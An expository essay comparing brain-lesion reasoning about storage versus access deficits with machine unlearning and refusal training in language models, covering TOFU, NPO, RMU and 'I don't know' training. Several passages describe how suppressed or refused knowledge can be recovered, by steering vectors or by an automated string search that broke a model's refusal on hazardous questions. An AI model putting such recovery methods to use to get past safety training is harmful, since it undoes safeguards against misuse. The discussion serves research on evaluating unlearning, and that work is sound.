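# Suppression versus damage: where the brain-lesion analogy for machine unlearning breaks down

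## What a lesion does, and what unlearning and refusal training do

A brain lesion is physical damage that removes or disconnects tissue. Sometimes the patient can no longer access a piece of knowledge from one kind of input but can still access it from another. *Grounded understanding of abstract concepts* recounts the case of patient T.O.B., first described by McCarthy and colleagues, who could not recognise the spoken names of animals but described animals well from photographs. Some language models show a pattern that looks much the same. In *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) trained a model to forget facts about invented writers, using Hindi questions spelled in Latin letters. For one question, about the genre of a writer named Kalkidan Abera, the model's likelihood for the correct answer fell from 0.538 to less than 0.001. For the same question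 in Hindi's own script, it was 0.984 before the training and 0.955 after.

Clinicians who meet a patient like T.O.B. ask whether the knowledge is gone (a storage deficit) or intact but out of reach (an access deficit). A loss confined to one route to the knowledge is a main clue that it is out of reach. This inference assumes subtractivity, meaning that a lesion removes parts of a normal system and adds no new mechanism. Training can add mechanisms. Machine unlearning, which is further training meant to make a model behave as if it had never seen certain data, changes the model's weights in whatever direction improves a score, and this can create a block that switches on for only some inputs. A model may therefore show the patient's pattern because of an added mechanism, which no patient has. We need to determine which clinical inferences carry over to trained models, which mislead, and why.

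### How a transformer arrives at an answer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer works on text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers often thousands long, and passes these vectors up through a stack of layers. The vector at a given layer and position is the hidden state. Each layer reads the hidden states, works out two corrections and adds them on. Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*, write the step as

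X(ℓ+1) = X(ℓ) + M(ℓ) + A(ℓ)

where X(ℓ) is the hidden state entering layer ℓ, A(ℓ) is the output of the layer's attention component, and M(ℓ) is the output of its feed-forward network, also called the MLP. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the hidden state into one score for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. The model picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again.

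Attention moves information between positions. In the question "What genre does Carmen Montenegro write in?" the name comes several tokens before the answer, and attention carries what the model has retrieved about the name to the position where the answer begins. The feed-forward network works on one position at a time, and researchers generally treat it as the main store of facts.

How it stores them is partly a matter of interpretation. The most influential reading comes from *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020). On this reading a layer holds a set of key vectors k and an equal number of value vectors v. The network compares the incoming hidden state x with each key and passes the result through a simple non-linear function f, which yields one coefficient m per key. The output is the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its coefficient:

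M = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + … + mₙvₙ, where mᵢ = f(kᵢ · x)

The paper conjectures that each key detects a pattern in the input and that the paired value represents the tokens likely to follow that pattern. Keys and values are weights, so they stay fixed after training, while the model computes new coefficients for each input. According to *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), a layer typically has about four times as many pairs as the hidden state has numbers, so a layer with a hidden state of 4,096 numbers would have about 16,000 pairs.

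Two pairs are enough to see the problem. Suppose the output has two numbers, a score for "historical" and a score for "romance", and the correct answer is "historical". Let v₁ = (3, 0), which pushes for the right answer, and v₂ = (1, 1), which pushes for naming some genre and favours neither. A question in Latin letters produces the coefficients 2 and 1:

2 × (3, 0) + 1 × (1, 1) = (7, 1)

With those scores the model gives "historical" a probability of about 99.8%. Now delete v₁ by setting it to zero:

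2 × (0, 0) + 1 × (1, 1) = (1, 1)

The model is down to a coin toss. Next, put v₁ back and let its coefficient fall to zero instead:

0 × (3, 0) + 1 × (1, 1) = (1, 1)

Deleting the value vector and zeroing its coefficient produce the same output. Deletion is damage, meaning that the stored knowledge itself is lost or corrupted. Zeroing the coefficient is suppression, because (3, 0) is still in the weights but does not reach the output.

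How the coefficient became zero also matters. Suppose the key for v₁ is (2, 1.5), where 2 is the weight for Latin letters and 1.5 is the weight for Hindi script, and f replaces any negative result with zero. A lesion could cut the connection for Latin letters and leave a key of (0, 1.5). Training could produce the same key, but it could also push the weight below zero and leave, for instance, (−2, 1.5). The scores are then as follows.

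| State of the network | Latin letters | Hindi script | Both in one prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (7, 1) | (5.5, 1) | (11.5, 1) |
| Value vector deleted | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Connection cut, key (0, 1.5) | (1, 1) | (5.5, 1) | (5.5, 1) |
| Connection reversed, key (−2, 1.5) | (1, 1) | (5.5, 1) | (1, 1) |

Testing one script at a time reveals no difference between the network with the cut connection and the one with the reversed connection. With both scripts in the prompt, the first network still answers by the surviving route, but in the second the Latin letters count against the answer and block the other route as well. The reversed connection is an example of input-conditioned gating, which is suppression that switches on only when the model detects certain inputs. A lesion can change a connection's weight from 2 to 0, but under subtractivity it cannot change it to −2.

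In real networks, a fact is usually spread over many vectors in many layers, and the same vector may serve many facts. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) stress in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that nobody can cleanly locate and delete one contained piece of information in a model's parameters, as they could in a database. Nobody can simply look up whether the equivalent of (3, 0) is still there, which is why the kind of indirect evidence clinicians use is attractive.

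### What unlearning aims at

An unlearning task divides the training data into a forget set, which the model should unlearn, and a retain set, which it should keep. Ideally, the resulting model behaves like one trained in the same way on the retain set alone. Papers call this comparison model the oracle, the retrained model or the retain model, but "never-taught reference model" is a plainer name. Training one from scratch is the obvious way to get rid of unwanted data, but it is usually too expensive for a large commercial model.

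To avoid retraining a model from scratch, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) used fictional data in *TOFU*. They had GPT-4 invent 200 authors, such as the historical novelist Carmen Montenegro, and write 20 questions and answers about each. They then fine-tuned existing models on the whole collection, giving them a short extra round of training. Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters, went from 0.36 to 0.98 on a measure of word overlap with the correct answers. The task is to make the model forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors (1%, 5% or 10% of the data). Since the authors appear nowhere else, the model could have learned about them only during fine-tuning, and a never-taught reference requires only a second round of fine-tuning without the forget set. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) describes TOFU as the de facto testbed for unlearning in language models.

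TOFU scores forgetting by comparing the unlearned model with a reference model that was never taught the forget set. For each forget-set question, Maini and colleagues divide the average probability of several wrong answers by the probability of a reworded correct one, and call the result the truth ratio. They compare the two models' ratios with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two distributions. A high p-value means that the test did not detect a difference between the models, which counts as good forgetting. When the forget set was 1% of the data, none of the four methods they tried passed the conventional threshold of 0.05. With larger forget sets some models did pass, but by then they were useless for anything else. One unlearned model's answer to a question about an author's future plans ended in repetitions of the word "running".

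Matching the reference is a different demand from driving the right answer to zero, and the difference is easy to miss. A never-taught model will still hit on the right genre now and then. Skow and colleagues build this into their measure of what is left after unlearning:

R = (p_unlearned − p_never-taught) / (p_original − p_never-taught)

Here p is the average likelihood of the correct answers under each model. R is 1 if the model has forgotten nothing and 0 if it matches the reference, and it can fall below 0. For one common method, gradient difference, the removal (1 − R) averaged 110.5% over questions asked and answered in languages not used for the unlearning, so the correct answers had become less likely than in a model that had never been trained on them. General damage to the model could cause this, but so could a surviving trace of the right answer that steers the model away from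 it, since a model with no knowledge of a fact cannot avoid that fact in particular.

### The training objectives

Most methods that retrain the model's weights fit one template:

L = L_forget + λ · L_retain

Training adjusts the weights to minimize L. The forget loss falls as the model does worse, by some specified measure, on the forget set. The retain loss rises if the model gets worse elsewhere, and λ sets how much the retain loss counts toward L.

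Gradient ascent is the crudest version and uses no retain loss. Ordinary training lowers the prediction loss −log π(y|x), where π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives to answer y after question x. Gradient ascent raises that loss on the forget set to try to reverse the original learning, but the loss has no upper limit. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, show on a simple classifier that an example the model already gets wrong continues to change the weights as much as before. On TOFU, the language model soon produces gibberish and its performance on other tasks drops to zero, a failure they call catastrophic collapse. Gradient difference helps by adding the ordinary prediction loss on the retain set.

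Negative preference optimisation (NPO) attacks the runaway pull directly. It borrows from preference optimisation, a way of training on pairs of responses in which people have marked one as better; training makes the better response more likely and the worse one less likely, relative to a frozen copy of the starting model. NPO keeps only the worse half and puts the forget-set answers there:

L_NPO = (2/β) · average of log(1 + r^β), where r = π(y|x) / π_start(y|x)

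The ratio r is the answer's current probability divided by its probability before unlearning, and β is a constant. Differentiating gives the gradient used in gradient ascent, multiplied by 2r^β / (1 + r^β). With β = 1, that weight starts at 1 and falls to about 0.02 when the answer is a hundredth as likely as it was, so examples the model already gets wrong soon have little effect on training. Zhang and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the drift towards collapse is exponentially slower than with gradient ascent. They report the first reasonable results for forgetting half of TOFU.

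Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) leaves the answers alone and works on the hidden states. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, designed it to take out hazardous knowledge, which they measure with 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biological, chemical and computer security. At one chosen layer the loss is

L = ‖h(x_forget) − c·u‖² + α · ‖h(x_retain) − h_start(x_retain)‖²

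where h is the hidden state, u is a random direction drawn once and then kept fixed, c is a scale and α does the job of λ. On hazardous text the training drags the hidden state towards a meaningless vector, and on other text it holds the hidden state where it was. Only three layers change. In the chat model Zephyr-7B, accuracy on the biology questions fell from 63.7% to 31.2%, with 25% expected from guessing, while a broad test of general knowledge slipped only from 58.1% to 57.1%. Li and colleagues themselves allow that, with so few layers altered, RMU perhaps obfuscates the knowledge more than it unlearns it.

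The last method trains the model to say "I don't know". Maini and colleagues pair each forget-set question with one of a hundred versions of that reply, then train the model in the ordinary way on these pairs and the retain set.

None of these formulas includes a term for value vectors or anywhere else a fact might be stored. Four of the five depend on the probability of certain words after certain prompts, and RMU depends on a hidden state partway through the network. In the two-vector example, if the forget set contains only questions in Latin letters, the network with the deleted value and the network with the reversed connection have exactly the same forget loss, so erasing the fact lowers the loss no more than suppressing it does.

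### Refusal training has a different target

Refusal training teaches a model to decline certain requests, such as those for instructions on making anthrax. Developers train the model on examples where the preferred response is a refusal if the request is harmful and a helpful answer if it is ordinary, often using the preference methods that NPO derives from. Li and colleagues describe refusal training as the primary safeguard against misuse.

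Refusal training succeeds when the model refuses the requests it should refuse and answers the rest. The model can keep the knowledge, but it must be able to tell which requests to turn down. Withholding an answer depending on the request is therefore the intended design in refusal training, whereas in unlearning it is at best a side effect. Bogen and colleagues make the related point about copyright that an output filter that blocks pictures of Spiderman has to be able to identify Spiderman.

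The target behaviour also differs. A model that was never taught about an author will often make something up when asked about them. A model that declines to answer about exactly the forgotten authors behaves differently from this reference model, and an attentive questioner can work out which names were on the list. By that standard, "I don't know" training is closer to refusal training than to unlearning, although the literature classifies it as unlearning. Maini and colleagues recognise the problem and ask how anyone could know whether a model that abstains still contains the information.

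### One word for two goals

Some of the confusion arises because researchers use "unlearning" both for taking information out of a model and for keeping it out of the model's outputs. Bogen and colleagues call these goals targeted removal and targeted suppression. They count only retraining without the data, or methods with comparable guarantees, as removal. By that standard, most of what is called unlearning in language models is suppression, which in their view has more in common with alignment (training models to behave as intended) than with unlearning.

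Removing information from a model and suppressing it in the output are separate goals, and achieving one does not secure the other. A suppressed fact may still be in the parameters and still influence the output. Even after removal, a fact can come back through generalisation. For example, a model retrained from scratch without a particular telephone number in its training data may still produce that number, because it has learned what telephone numbers look like.

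Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of the field, sort methods by what their designers intend. Gradient ascent and NPO go under removal, while RMU and "I don't know" training go under suppression. This sorting is useful, but a method's intent can be described in different ways. The Center for AI Safety's *The WMDP Benchmark*, a web page announcing an earlier version of RMU under the name CUT, contrasted it with safeguards that only teach a model to refuse and presented it as removing hazardous knowledge altogether. Training intended to remove knowledge also may not do so. Ren and colleagues review evidence that after gradient ascent the hidden states for forget-set questions form their own cluster, separate from those for retained questions and for questions the model had never seen. If the forget set had become unfamiliar to the model, its hidden states should have been grouped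 with those for the never-seen questions.

### Four states behind one failed answer

A model that fails a question may be in any of four conditions. The two-vector example can represent them all.

The model may never have learned the fact. In that case the vector (3, 0) never formed, and the model guesses from whatever else it learned about authors and genres. The never-taught reference is in this state. Its guess can still be correct, as in the telephone number example.

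The knowledge may be damaged, meaning that training built (3, 0) and something later erased or corrupted it. This corresponds to what clinicians call a storage deficit. The model can score the same as one that never learned the knowledge, but it may also have lost other knowledge that relied on the same weights.

In a suppressed model, (3, 0) is intact but its coefficient is zero, either for every input or only for inputs that activate a gate. The nearest clinical term is access deficit. The usual evidence for this condition is that the answer can be recovered without teaching it again. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) reports that adding a steering vector (a fixed vector applied to the hidden states while the model runs) restored supposedly unlearned knowledge across several languages, with no retraining and no access to the unlearned data.

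Finally, the model may be intact but "unwilling" to answer, meaning only that training has made it favor refusal. Here the coefficient is normal and "historical" gets its full score of 7, but another part of the network gives "I can't help with that" a 12. This case overlaps with suppression, because in both the knowledge is present but the answer does not come out. The practical difference is that here the model fully works out the answer but scores the refusal higher, so a modest change in the scores may be enough to release the answer. In a relevant test, Li and colleagues took two hazardous questions that the chat model Yi-34B refused to answer and had a program search for strings of text that would break the refusal. The search succeeded in fewer than 50 steps. Against the same model after RMU, it had produced only gibberish after 2,500 steps. Two prompts are a small sample, and the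 result could mean either that RMU erased the knowledge or that it blocked the answer in a way this particular search could not overcome.

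## Patients who lost knowledge through one route, and what clinicians infer

McCarthy and Warrington asked the patient T.O.B. about living things and man-made objects, presenting each kind both as spoken names and as pictures. Lambon Ralph, Patterson and Hodges (1997) recount in *The relationship between naming and semantic knowledge for different categories* that he had trouble with the spoken names of living things and did significantly better in the other three conditions.

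Those three conditions narrow down the fault. T.O.B. could understand speech and put a description into words, because he managed with the names of man-made objects. He still knew about animals in some form, because pictures brought the knowledge out. His knowledge of animals may have been intact but no longer reachable from spoken names, in which case he lost only a connection. Warrington and McCarthy instead proposed that the brain keeps separate stores for what words evoke and what pictures evoke, each divided by category, and that a patient can have damage to any one of the four. On their account, T.O.B. lost the body of knowledge about animals that words evoke, and the pictures drew on a different one.

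J.B.R., a 23-year-old student recovering from a brain infection, also had trouble with living things, but through every route that Warrington and Shallice tried. Farah quotes their report in *Visual Agnosia*, a survey of disorders of visual recognition. J.B.R. named or described nearly all of 48 pictures of inanimate objects, but almost none of 48 pictures of living things. He also failed to identify living things by touch. When asked to define spoken words, he called a briefcase a "small case used by students to carry papers", but a snail was "an insect animal" and an ostrich was "unusual". Sixteen years later, other researchers found that he could still name only 30% of living things, against 54% of nonliving ones. Because his loss appeared on every route tested and lasted for years, it looks much more like missing knowledge than T.O.B.'s does.

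### A man who could mime a boot but called it a hat

Optic aphasia is a failure to name things by sight in people who evidently see and recognise them. In 1973, Lhermitte and Beauvois described one of the most thoroughly studied cases, that of Jules F., who had had a stroke at the back of the left hemisphere. Farah reports his naming errors for each way of presenting the object.

| Presentation | Naming errors | Error rate |
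|---|---|---|
| Spoken definition | 5 of 125 | 4% |
| Characteristic noise | 1 of 25 | 4% |
| Touch | 11 of 120 | 9% |
| Sight (objects and pictures) | 35 of 130 | 27% |

These scores alone would be consistent with bad eyesight. Lhermitte and Beauvois therefore showed him 100 pictures of common objects and looked at his gestures. Whenever he mimed using an object, he did it correctly, even when he got the name wrong. For a picture of a boot, he pretended to pull one on and said "hat". On another trial he called a tree a house with a straw roof, apparently because he had seen a house earlier. When the experimenters asked him to draw what he had seen, he drew a tree while insisting that he was drawing the roof.

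To name a thing you see, you presumably go from sight to meaning and then from meaning to the name. Jules F.'s miming suggests that he could take the first step, and his naming from touch and from definitions suggests that he could take the second. Farah points out that damage at any single point in this sequence would not produce his pattern.

Two partial lesions might together explain why a patient can't name a seen object but can mime its use and name it from a definition. Farah, Sitton and Mozer built a small neural network with one pathway from vision to meaning and another from meaning to names. Such a network settles into patterns it has learned, so it can clean up a slightly noisy signal. Suppose, using invented numbers, that it can correct up to 1 unit of noise and that each lesion adds 0.7. Miming a seen object uses only the first damaged pathway, and naming an object from its definition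 uses only the second, so the network can correct the noise in both cases. Naming a seen object uses both pathways, and the network fails because the noise reaches 1.4. The patient then has a loss confined to one combination of input and output, even though no part of the brain is reserved for that combination and no knowledge is missing.

Farah finds some support in a 1966 experiment by Bisiach on patients with anomia, a general difficulty in finding words. The patients named full-colour paintings best, line drawings less well, and line drawings with stray marks worst, and poorer recognition explained only part of the difference. In effect, Bisiach added a visual difficulty to their existing difficulty with naming. The result is suggestive, but his patients did not have optic aphasia, and several rival accounts of that disorder are still under consideration.

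### Languages that go and come back

Some bilingual patients lose one of their languages after a brain injury and recover it months later without being taught. A few alternate between languages, and Paradis, Goldblum and Abidi reported two such patients in 1982. In *What bilingual aphasia tells us about language processing in the unilingual brain*, Paradis asks what could explain a patient who speaks French but not Arabic on Monday, and Arabic but not French on Tuesday. Her Arabic must still have been there on Monday, because she could not speak it a day later if the stroke had destroyed the tissue that held it.

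The French neurologist Pitres proposed in 1895 that a missing language is inhibited, temporarily or permanently, and that the tissue behind it is intact but not working. Paradis developed this into the activation threshold hypothesis, in which a word's threshold is the amount of impulses needed to make it available. Each use lowers the threshold, and disuse slowly raises it. Understanding a word takes fewer impulses than saying it, partly because the sound of the word supplies some of them. For example, a speaker might produce 12 units unaided and gain 6 more from hearing a word. If injury raises the threshold for Arabic words from 10 to 15, she will understand Arabic but be unable to speak it. If the threshold rises to 20, she will be unable to do either, and the language will seem to be gone.

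Experiments on healthy bilinguals by David Green and others in the 1980s found that the language a person is not using never switches off completely, which fits the idea that this kind of control is a matter of degree. But alternation shows only that the missing language survived in the patients who got it back, which is less than Pitres claimed. If a patient never recovers the language, permanent inhibition looks the same as destruction.

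Some patients recover a language they learned at school but lose the mother tongue they spoke fluently. Paradis suggests that these patients may have lost the use of the automatic skills behind both languages and may be relying on words and rules they learned consciously. The brain stores this conscious knowledge elsewhere, and the patients had more of it for their second language. If so, their ability to speak the second language is not evidence that the automatic skills behind their mother tongue are intact.

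### Five signs of a lost store or a blocked one

In most patients the loss is steady, so clinicians need signs that do not depend on it fluctuating. Research that began with Warrington and Shallice in 1979 uses five: whether the patient fails the same items each time, does worse on rare words, benefits from hints, still knows broad categories, and performs differently when the test is slowed down.

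The model case of a storage deficit is semantic dementia, in which the temporal lobes waste away and general knowledge is lost. P.P., a 68-year-old woman whom Farah describes, could remember appointments and previous visits to the clinic, but when asked whether she had ever been to America, she replied "What's America?" She failed to recognise people by face, voice or description. According to *Disorders of representation and control in semantic cognition*, the first patients diagnosed with a storage deficit probably had semantic dementia.

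Item consistency is the most intuitive sign that knowledge is lost rather than hard to retrieve. If the entry for "giraffe" is gone, a patient should fail on it today and again next week, whereas a retrieval fault should affect different items on different days. But the same items can also fail repeatedly because some words are harder than others. Suppose a patient misses 40 of 100 pictures in each of two sessions. If the store has lost 40 items, the same 40 fail twice. If every attempt has a 40% chance of failing, about 16 items fail twice. Now suppose that nothing is lost, but 50 of the words are rare and fail 70% of the time, while the other 50 are common and fail 10% of the time. The patient still misses about 40 per session, but about 25 items fail twice instead of 16.

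In *The relationship between response consistency in picture naming and storage impairment*, van Scherpenberg, Fieder and colleagues (2019) tested ten people with the semantic variant of primary progressive aphasia, a newer name for much the same condition as semantic dementia, in three sessions close together. The participants were very consistent in which pictures they got right and wrong, even after the researchers controlled for each word's frequency, familiarity and the age at which people usually learn it. They were less consistent in the kind of mistake they made. A possible explanation is that a person who has lost knowledge of an object's distinctive features may name a similar object one day and give no answer the next.

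People who probably have storage loss fail consistently. Clinicians need the converse, that people who fail consistently have storage loss, and this is less certain. After some strokes, patients have trouble controlling their retrieval of knowledge, with both words and pictures. This condition, semantic aphasia, counts as an access deficit. *Disorders of representation and control in semantic cognition* lists low consistency among its signs, across tasks and even within them. But *Varieties of semantic 'access' deficit in Wernicke's aphasia and semantic aphasia* (Thompson, Robson and colleagues, 2015) describes these patients as highly consistent between words and pictures, and inconsistent between tasks that differ in how much control they demand. An access deficit can therefore look quite stable when clinicians repeat a test with the same demands.

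Word frequency was supposed to help distinguish storage loss from a retrieval fault. A common word has had more practice, so its entry should be sturdier and survive partial damage, but there is no obvious reason for a retrieval fault to spare it. *The contribution of executive control to semantic cognition* reports this contrast in patients, with strong effects of frequency and familiarity in semantic dementia and little effect in semantic aphasia. It suggests that common concepts take more control to handle because they have many associations, which could cancel out their usual advantage in semantic aphasia. However, Paradis's hypothesis, a pure access account, also predicts a frequency effect, since each use of a word lowers its activation threshold. Whether frequency counts as a sign of storage loss therefore depends on which theory of access one holds.

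Cues seem more decisive, since a hint should not be able to bring back knowledge that is gone. *The semantic storage loss score* bases a measurement on this idea. The examiner gives the first two sounds of each name a patient has missed and records the share of those names the patient then produces. A low share suggests a damaged store. Patients with semantic aphasia respond well to cues, and misleading cues make them perform worse.

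However, a cue can help a patient name a picture by supplying information the patient has lost. A patient who knows only that the picture shows a farm animal, and who guesses at random among ten names, has a 10% chance of saying "sheep". Hearing the opening sound "sh" raises the chance to nearly 100%, although most of what the patient once knew about sheep may be gone. A longer-lasting benefit is harder to explain this way. *The facilitation of picture naming in aphasia* (1985) describes four experiments in which patients matched words to pictures or made judgements about meaning, and then named the pictures later. These tasks helped naming for up to 24 hours, whereas information about the sound of the name helped only briefly. Better access to stored knowledge could produce the lasting effect, but so could some relearning, so the result does not show whether that knowledge was damaged.

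The fourth sign is knowledge of the broad category. J.B.R. could say that a daffodil was a plant and nothing more. The reasoning is that a gradually decaying store should lose particular facts before general ones, because many related items share the general facts, whereas a retrieval failure should affect the whole entry. Optic aphasia does not fit this rule well. One patient had no difficulty pairing an envelope with a stamp rather than with a cube or some stairs, but performed at chance when choosing whether a palm tree or a fir tree went with a pyramid. Such patients can name objects from definitions and by touch, so their store is unlikely to have decayed. Farah suggests that the harder pairings may need silent naming, which these patients cannot do from sight.

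Presentation rate is the least familiar of the five. Retrieving one item may make related items temporarily harder to retrieve, or the item itself may stay active and interfere with later retrieval. A pause between trials lets these effects fade but does not restore lost knowledge, so clinicians take improvement on a slower test as evidence of an access deficit. The standard task repeats a small set of related items over several rounds, so the right answer on one trial becomes a wrong option on the next. Patients with access deficits tend to get worse over the rounds.

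Thompson and colleagues gave this kind of task to 13 people with semantic aphasia and 8 with Wernicke's aphasia, a condition in which people speak fluently, often with garbled words, but understand speech poorly. Unlike most earlier studies, this one did not select patients because their performance declined with repetition. The semantic aphasia group began well and deteriorated as competition between concepts built up. The Wernicke's group improved at first, possibly because repetition helped them get from the sound or picture to the concept. Damage to the prefrontal cortex predicted the later decline in both groups. "Access deficit" seems to cover at least two faults. Repetition helps with difficulty activating a concept but worsens difficulty choosing between concepts that are already active.

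A patient can also have both a storage disorder and an access disorder. *Semantic Dementia Shows both Storage and Access Disorders of Semantic Memory* reports on three patients who consistently failed on some items but knew others. When the researchers cut the display time for the known items from 300 to 20 milliseconds, naming fell sharply, and by more than in a comparison group with Alzheimer's disease. They interpreted this as an access disorder in addition to the storage disorder. The evidence is thin, with only three patients, and the storage disorder alone might explain the drop, since patients whose stored knowledge has lost some detail might need a longer look at a picture to name it.

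The deeper objection to all five signs is that each depends on a theory of how the brain stores and retrieves concepts. For example, consistent failure points to lost storage if access means a fluctuating signal, but if access means a particular connection, cutting that connection causes failures just as consistent as erasing the concept would. *Evaluating semantic control with transcranial magnetic stimulation* counts four main theories of access deficits after stroke and concludes that none explains all the behaviour. Defenders of the distinction can answer that the signs tend to occur together. Patients with semantic dementia show strong frequency effects and get little help from cues, while patients with semantic aphasia show the reverse, along with wider problems in planning and control. That cluster is better evidence than any one sign, but it depends on having seen many patients with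 each disease.

### One store or several

T.O.B.'s case left open whether words and pictures give access to one body of knowledge or two. If there are two, a patient's success with pictures doesn't show whether the knowledge once accessed through words survives. In *Semantic systems or system?*, Riddoch, Humphreys and colleagues reviewed three kinds of evidence on the question: naming failures, effects of cues, and losses of knowledge, each limited to one sense.

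R.M., an Italian woman with a progressive language disorder, is among the best cases for separate stores of knowledge. *Gogi aphasia or semantic dementia?* (Lambon Ralph and Howard, 2000) retells her case. She stared at the examiners when they asked her to show how to cook spaghetti, but when they put real spaghetti in front of her, she quickly collected what she needed and acted out the cooking in detail. Across a range of foods, she used 48 of 56 ingredients and implements correctly, but matched only 30 of the same 56 to their names, and 35 on a second attempt. Hart and Gordon's *Neural subsystems for object knowledge* likewise presents K.R., who could not name animals from either auditory or visual prompts, as direct evidence for a division between visual and language-based knowledge.

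R.M.'s better route, through pictures, was also impaired. She performed at chance when sorting pictures within a category, and she could give little or no information about some real foods, including aubergine and gnocchi, which an Italian would presumably have known well. Lambon Ralph and Howard argue that detailed testing of such patients usually shows that picture knowledge is damaged too, though less severely.

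They also showed how damage to a single store could produce the gap. Their network had 480 units representing meaning, and each of 50 concepts, in five categories, was a particular pattern over those units. Every concept had a "word" input and a "picture" input of 100 units each. The word patterns were random, because the sound "dog" doesn't resemble a dog. The picture patterns were copies of the first 100 meaning units with about one value in eight changed, because a thing's appearance is a partial guide to what it is. They trained the network to produce the right meaning from either input, then switched off random shares of the meaning units.

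The network did about equally well on words and pictures when damage was light, but much better on pictures when damage was heavier, even though both inputs led to the same damaged store. With 75% of the meaning units gone, all of the mistakes on pictures were other members of the right category, compared with 32% of the mistakes on words. Copying from the picture did not fully explain the advantage, because even on the 380 meaning units that the picture did not copy, the correct answers were closer to the original pattern with picture input (a match of 0.17, against 0.10 for words).

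A patient with this sort of damage would do well with pictures and poorly with names, and a clinician who inferred from the spared route that the store of knowledge was intact would be badly wrong. The network does not treat living things separately, so it does not by itself explain T.O.B.'s case. A related proposal from Lambon Ralph, Patterson and Hodges might. They suggest that people tell animals apart mainly by how they look, sound and move, and tools more by what they are for. Damage that removed sensory features would then impair knowledge of animals most, and a photograph would supply some of the missing features.

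Their own evidence came from ten people with Alzheimer's disease whom they followed over time. For each patient they found pairs of pictures, 42 in all, where the patient had once named both and could now name only one. They compared how the patient defined the two items from the spoken name at each stage. Definitions of the items that patients could no longer name had lost significantly more information. If pictures and words draw on separate stores, failing to name a picture of a tiger should not predict a poor definition of "tiger". The link is strong evidence for a shared store, although separate stores could produce some of it if knowledge of familiar things lasts longer in both. *Selective impairment of semantics in lexical processing* makes a similar case from one patient, K.E., who made the same kinds of errors at similar rates whether speaking, writing, reading or naming by touch.

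The strongest evidence for separate stores would be a double dissociation, in which one patient loses A and keeps B while another loses B and keeps A. A single patient who loses only A is weak evidence, because A may simply be harder than B. A second patient with the reverse pattern rules out that explanation, at least if both patients take the same tests. Paradis applies this logic to Japanese writing. Some patients lose the ability to read kana, which stand for sounds, but can still read kanji, which stand for words or parts of words. Others show the opposite pattern, and Paradis infers that the brain handles the two scripts in separable systems.

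For words and pictures, the evidence for the second half of the double dissociation is weak. Lambon Ralph and Howard know of only two patients who understood words better than pictures, and both also had trouble with visual perception, which would lower their picture scores even if their visual knowledge were intact. Even a clean double dissociation can be disputed. According to Hillis and Caramazza (1991), critics have questioned whether patients who lose one category of object and keep another show that knowledge is organised by category. *Rise and fall of modular orthodoxy* objects that researchers who phrase their questions in terms of distinct operations, and test a few select patients, have largely determined the answer in advance.

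A 2002 model by Plaut, which Farah reviews, falls between the one-store and two-store accounts. Its network has a single set of meaning units but a bias towards short connections. Units that lie between vision and language come to contribute more to naming what is seen, and units elsewhere contribute more to gesturing. A small lesion in the right place would then disrupt one pairing of input and output much more than the others, so patients could show sharp dissociations even though the system has no separate parts.

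### What the inferences assume about damage

Inferring how the mind is organised from a patient's behaviour depends on two assumptions: subtractivity, that damage removes parts of the mind without adding new ones, and locality, that the undamaged parts still work as before. If both hold, the patient's remaining abilities come from normal machinery, and the missing part was responsible for the lost ones.

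P.P.'s case is a problem for locality. Her disease damaged her general knowledge but largely spared her basic visual and spatial skills. Yet from the start she did badly at telling drawings of real objects from drawings of impossible ones, such as scissor blades on a screwdriver handle. She could at first match two photographs of one object taken from different angles, but soon fell to chance at that too. Researchers had designed both tests to require vision but no knowledge of what the objects are. Farah interprets the results as a sign that knowledge normally feeds back into vision and supports it, so losing knowledge degrades vision. A clinician who assumed locality would have diagnosed a second lesion. In a related effect, diaschisis, a region far from the injury stops working properly because it has lost its usual input, and may recover later.

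Subtractivity is also a questionable assumption because brains change after injury. Farah warns that reorganisation can greatly complicate inferences from a patient to the normal system. Coslett and Saffran proposed that their patients with optic aphasia interpreted what they saw with the right hemisphere, because the left hemisphere's store of knowledge was cut off from vision. The right hemisphere represents meaning more coarsely, which would explain why such patients succeed with broad categories and fail with fine ones. On this account, the spared ability comes from a system that contributes little to the task in healthy people. This is consistent with subtractivity if the system existed before the injury, but months of practice and therapy may well strengthen it, and the patient's performance would then reflect more than what the lesion spared.

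Inhibition is the most relevant complication, because it allows a pure removal to create a block. Suppose that one group of cells, B, suppresses a speaker's Arabic, and another group, C, keeps B quiet when she wants to speak it. Write the drive reaching her Arabic words as

Arabic = f(2 − 2B), where B = f(1 − C)

and f again replaces negative results with zero. When she is healthy and speaking Arabic, C is 1, so B is 0 and the drive is 2. A stroke that destroys C sets it to 0. B rises to 1, and the drive falls to 0. The stroke has only removed cells, and the Arabic vocabulary is untouched, yet an active block now stands in front of it. If C were weakened and not destroyed, it might work on some days and fail on others, which is one way to get a language that comes and goes.

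So a patient can have suppression, and even a kind of gating, without violating subtractivity. The connection from B existed before the stroke, presumably because bilingual speakers need to hold one language back while they use the other. A stroke can leave an existing inhibitory connection like this one stuck on, but it can't build a new one around a chosen set of facts, such as everything about twenty particular authors, whereas an unlearning objective can reward a model for doing so.

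### Five inferences to test on models

Clinicians use each of the following inferences, and each has a direct counterpart for a model that has stopped giving an answer.

1. A spared route means an intact store. If a model still answers in Hindi script, it has kept the knowledge that it fails to produce in Latin letters.
2. Consistent failure means a lost store. If a model misses the same facts on every attempt and under every wording, the training has erased them.
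3. Help from cues means blocked access. If a hint brings out the answer, the model still held it.
4. Fast relearning means a surviving trace. If brief retraining restores a fact sooner than it would teach the fact to a model that never had it, some of the original learning remained.
5. A double dissociation means separate parts. If one intervention removes ability A and spares B, and another removes B and spares A, the two abilities depend on different parts of the network.

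## Theory and small models: why training tends to add a gate

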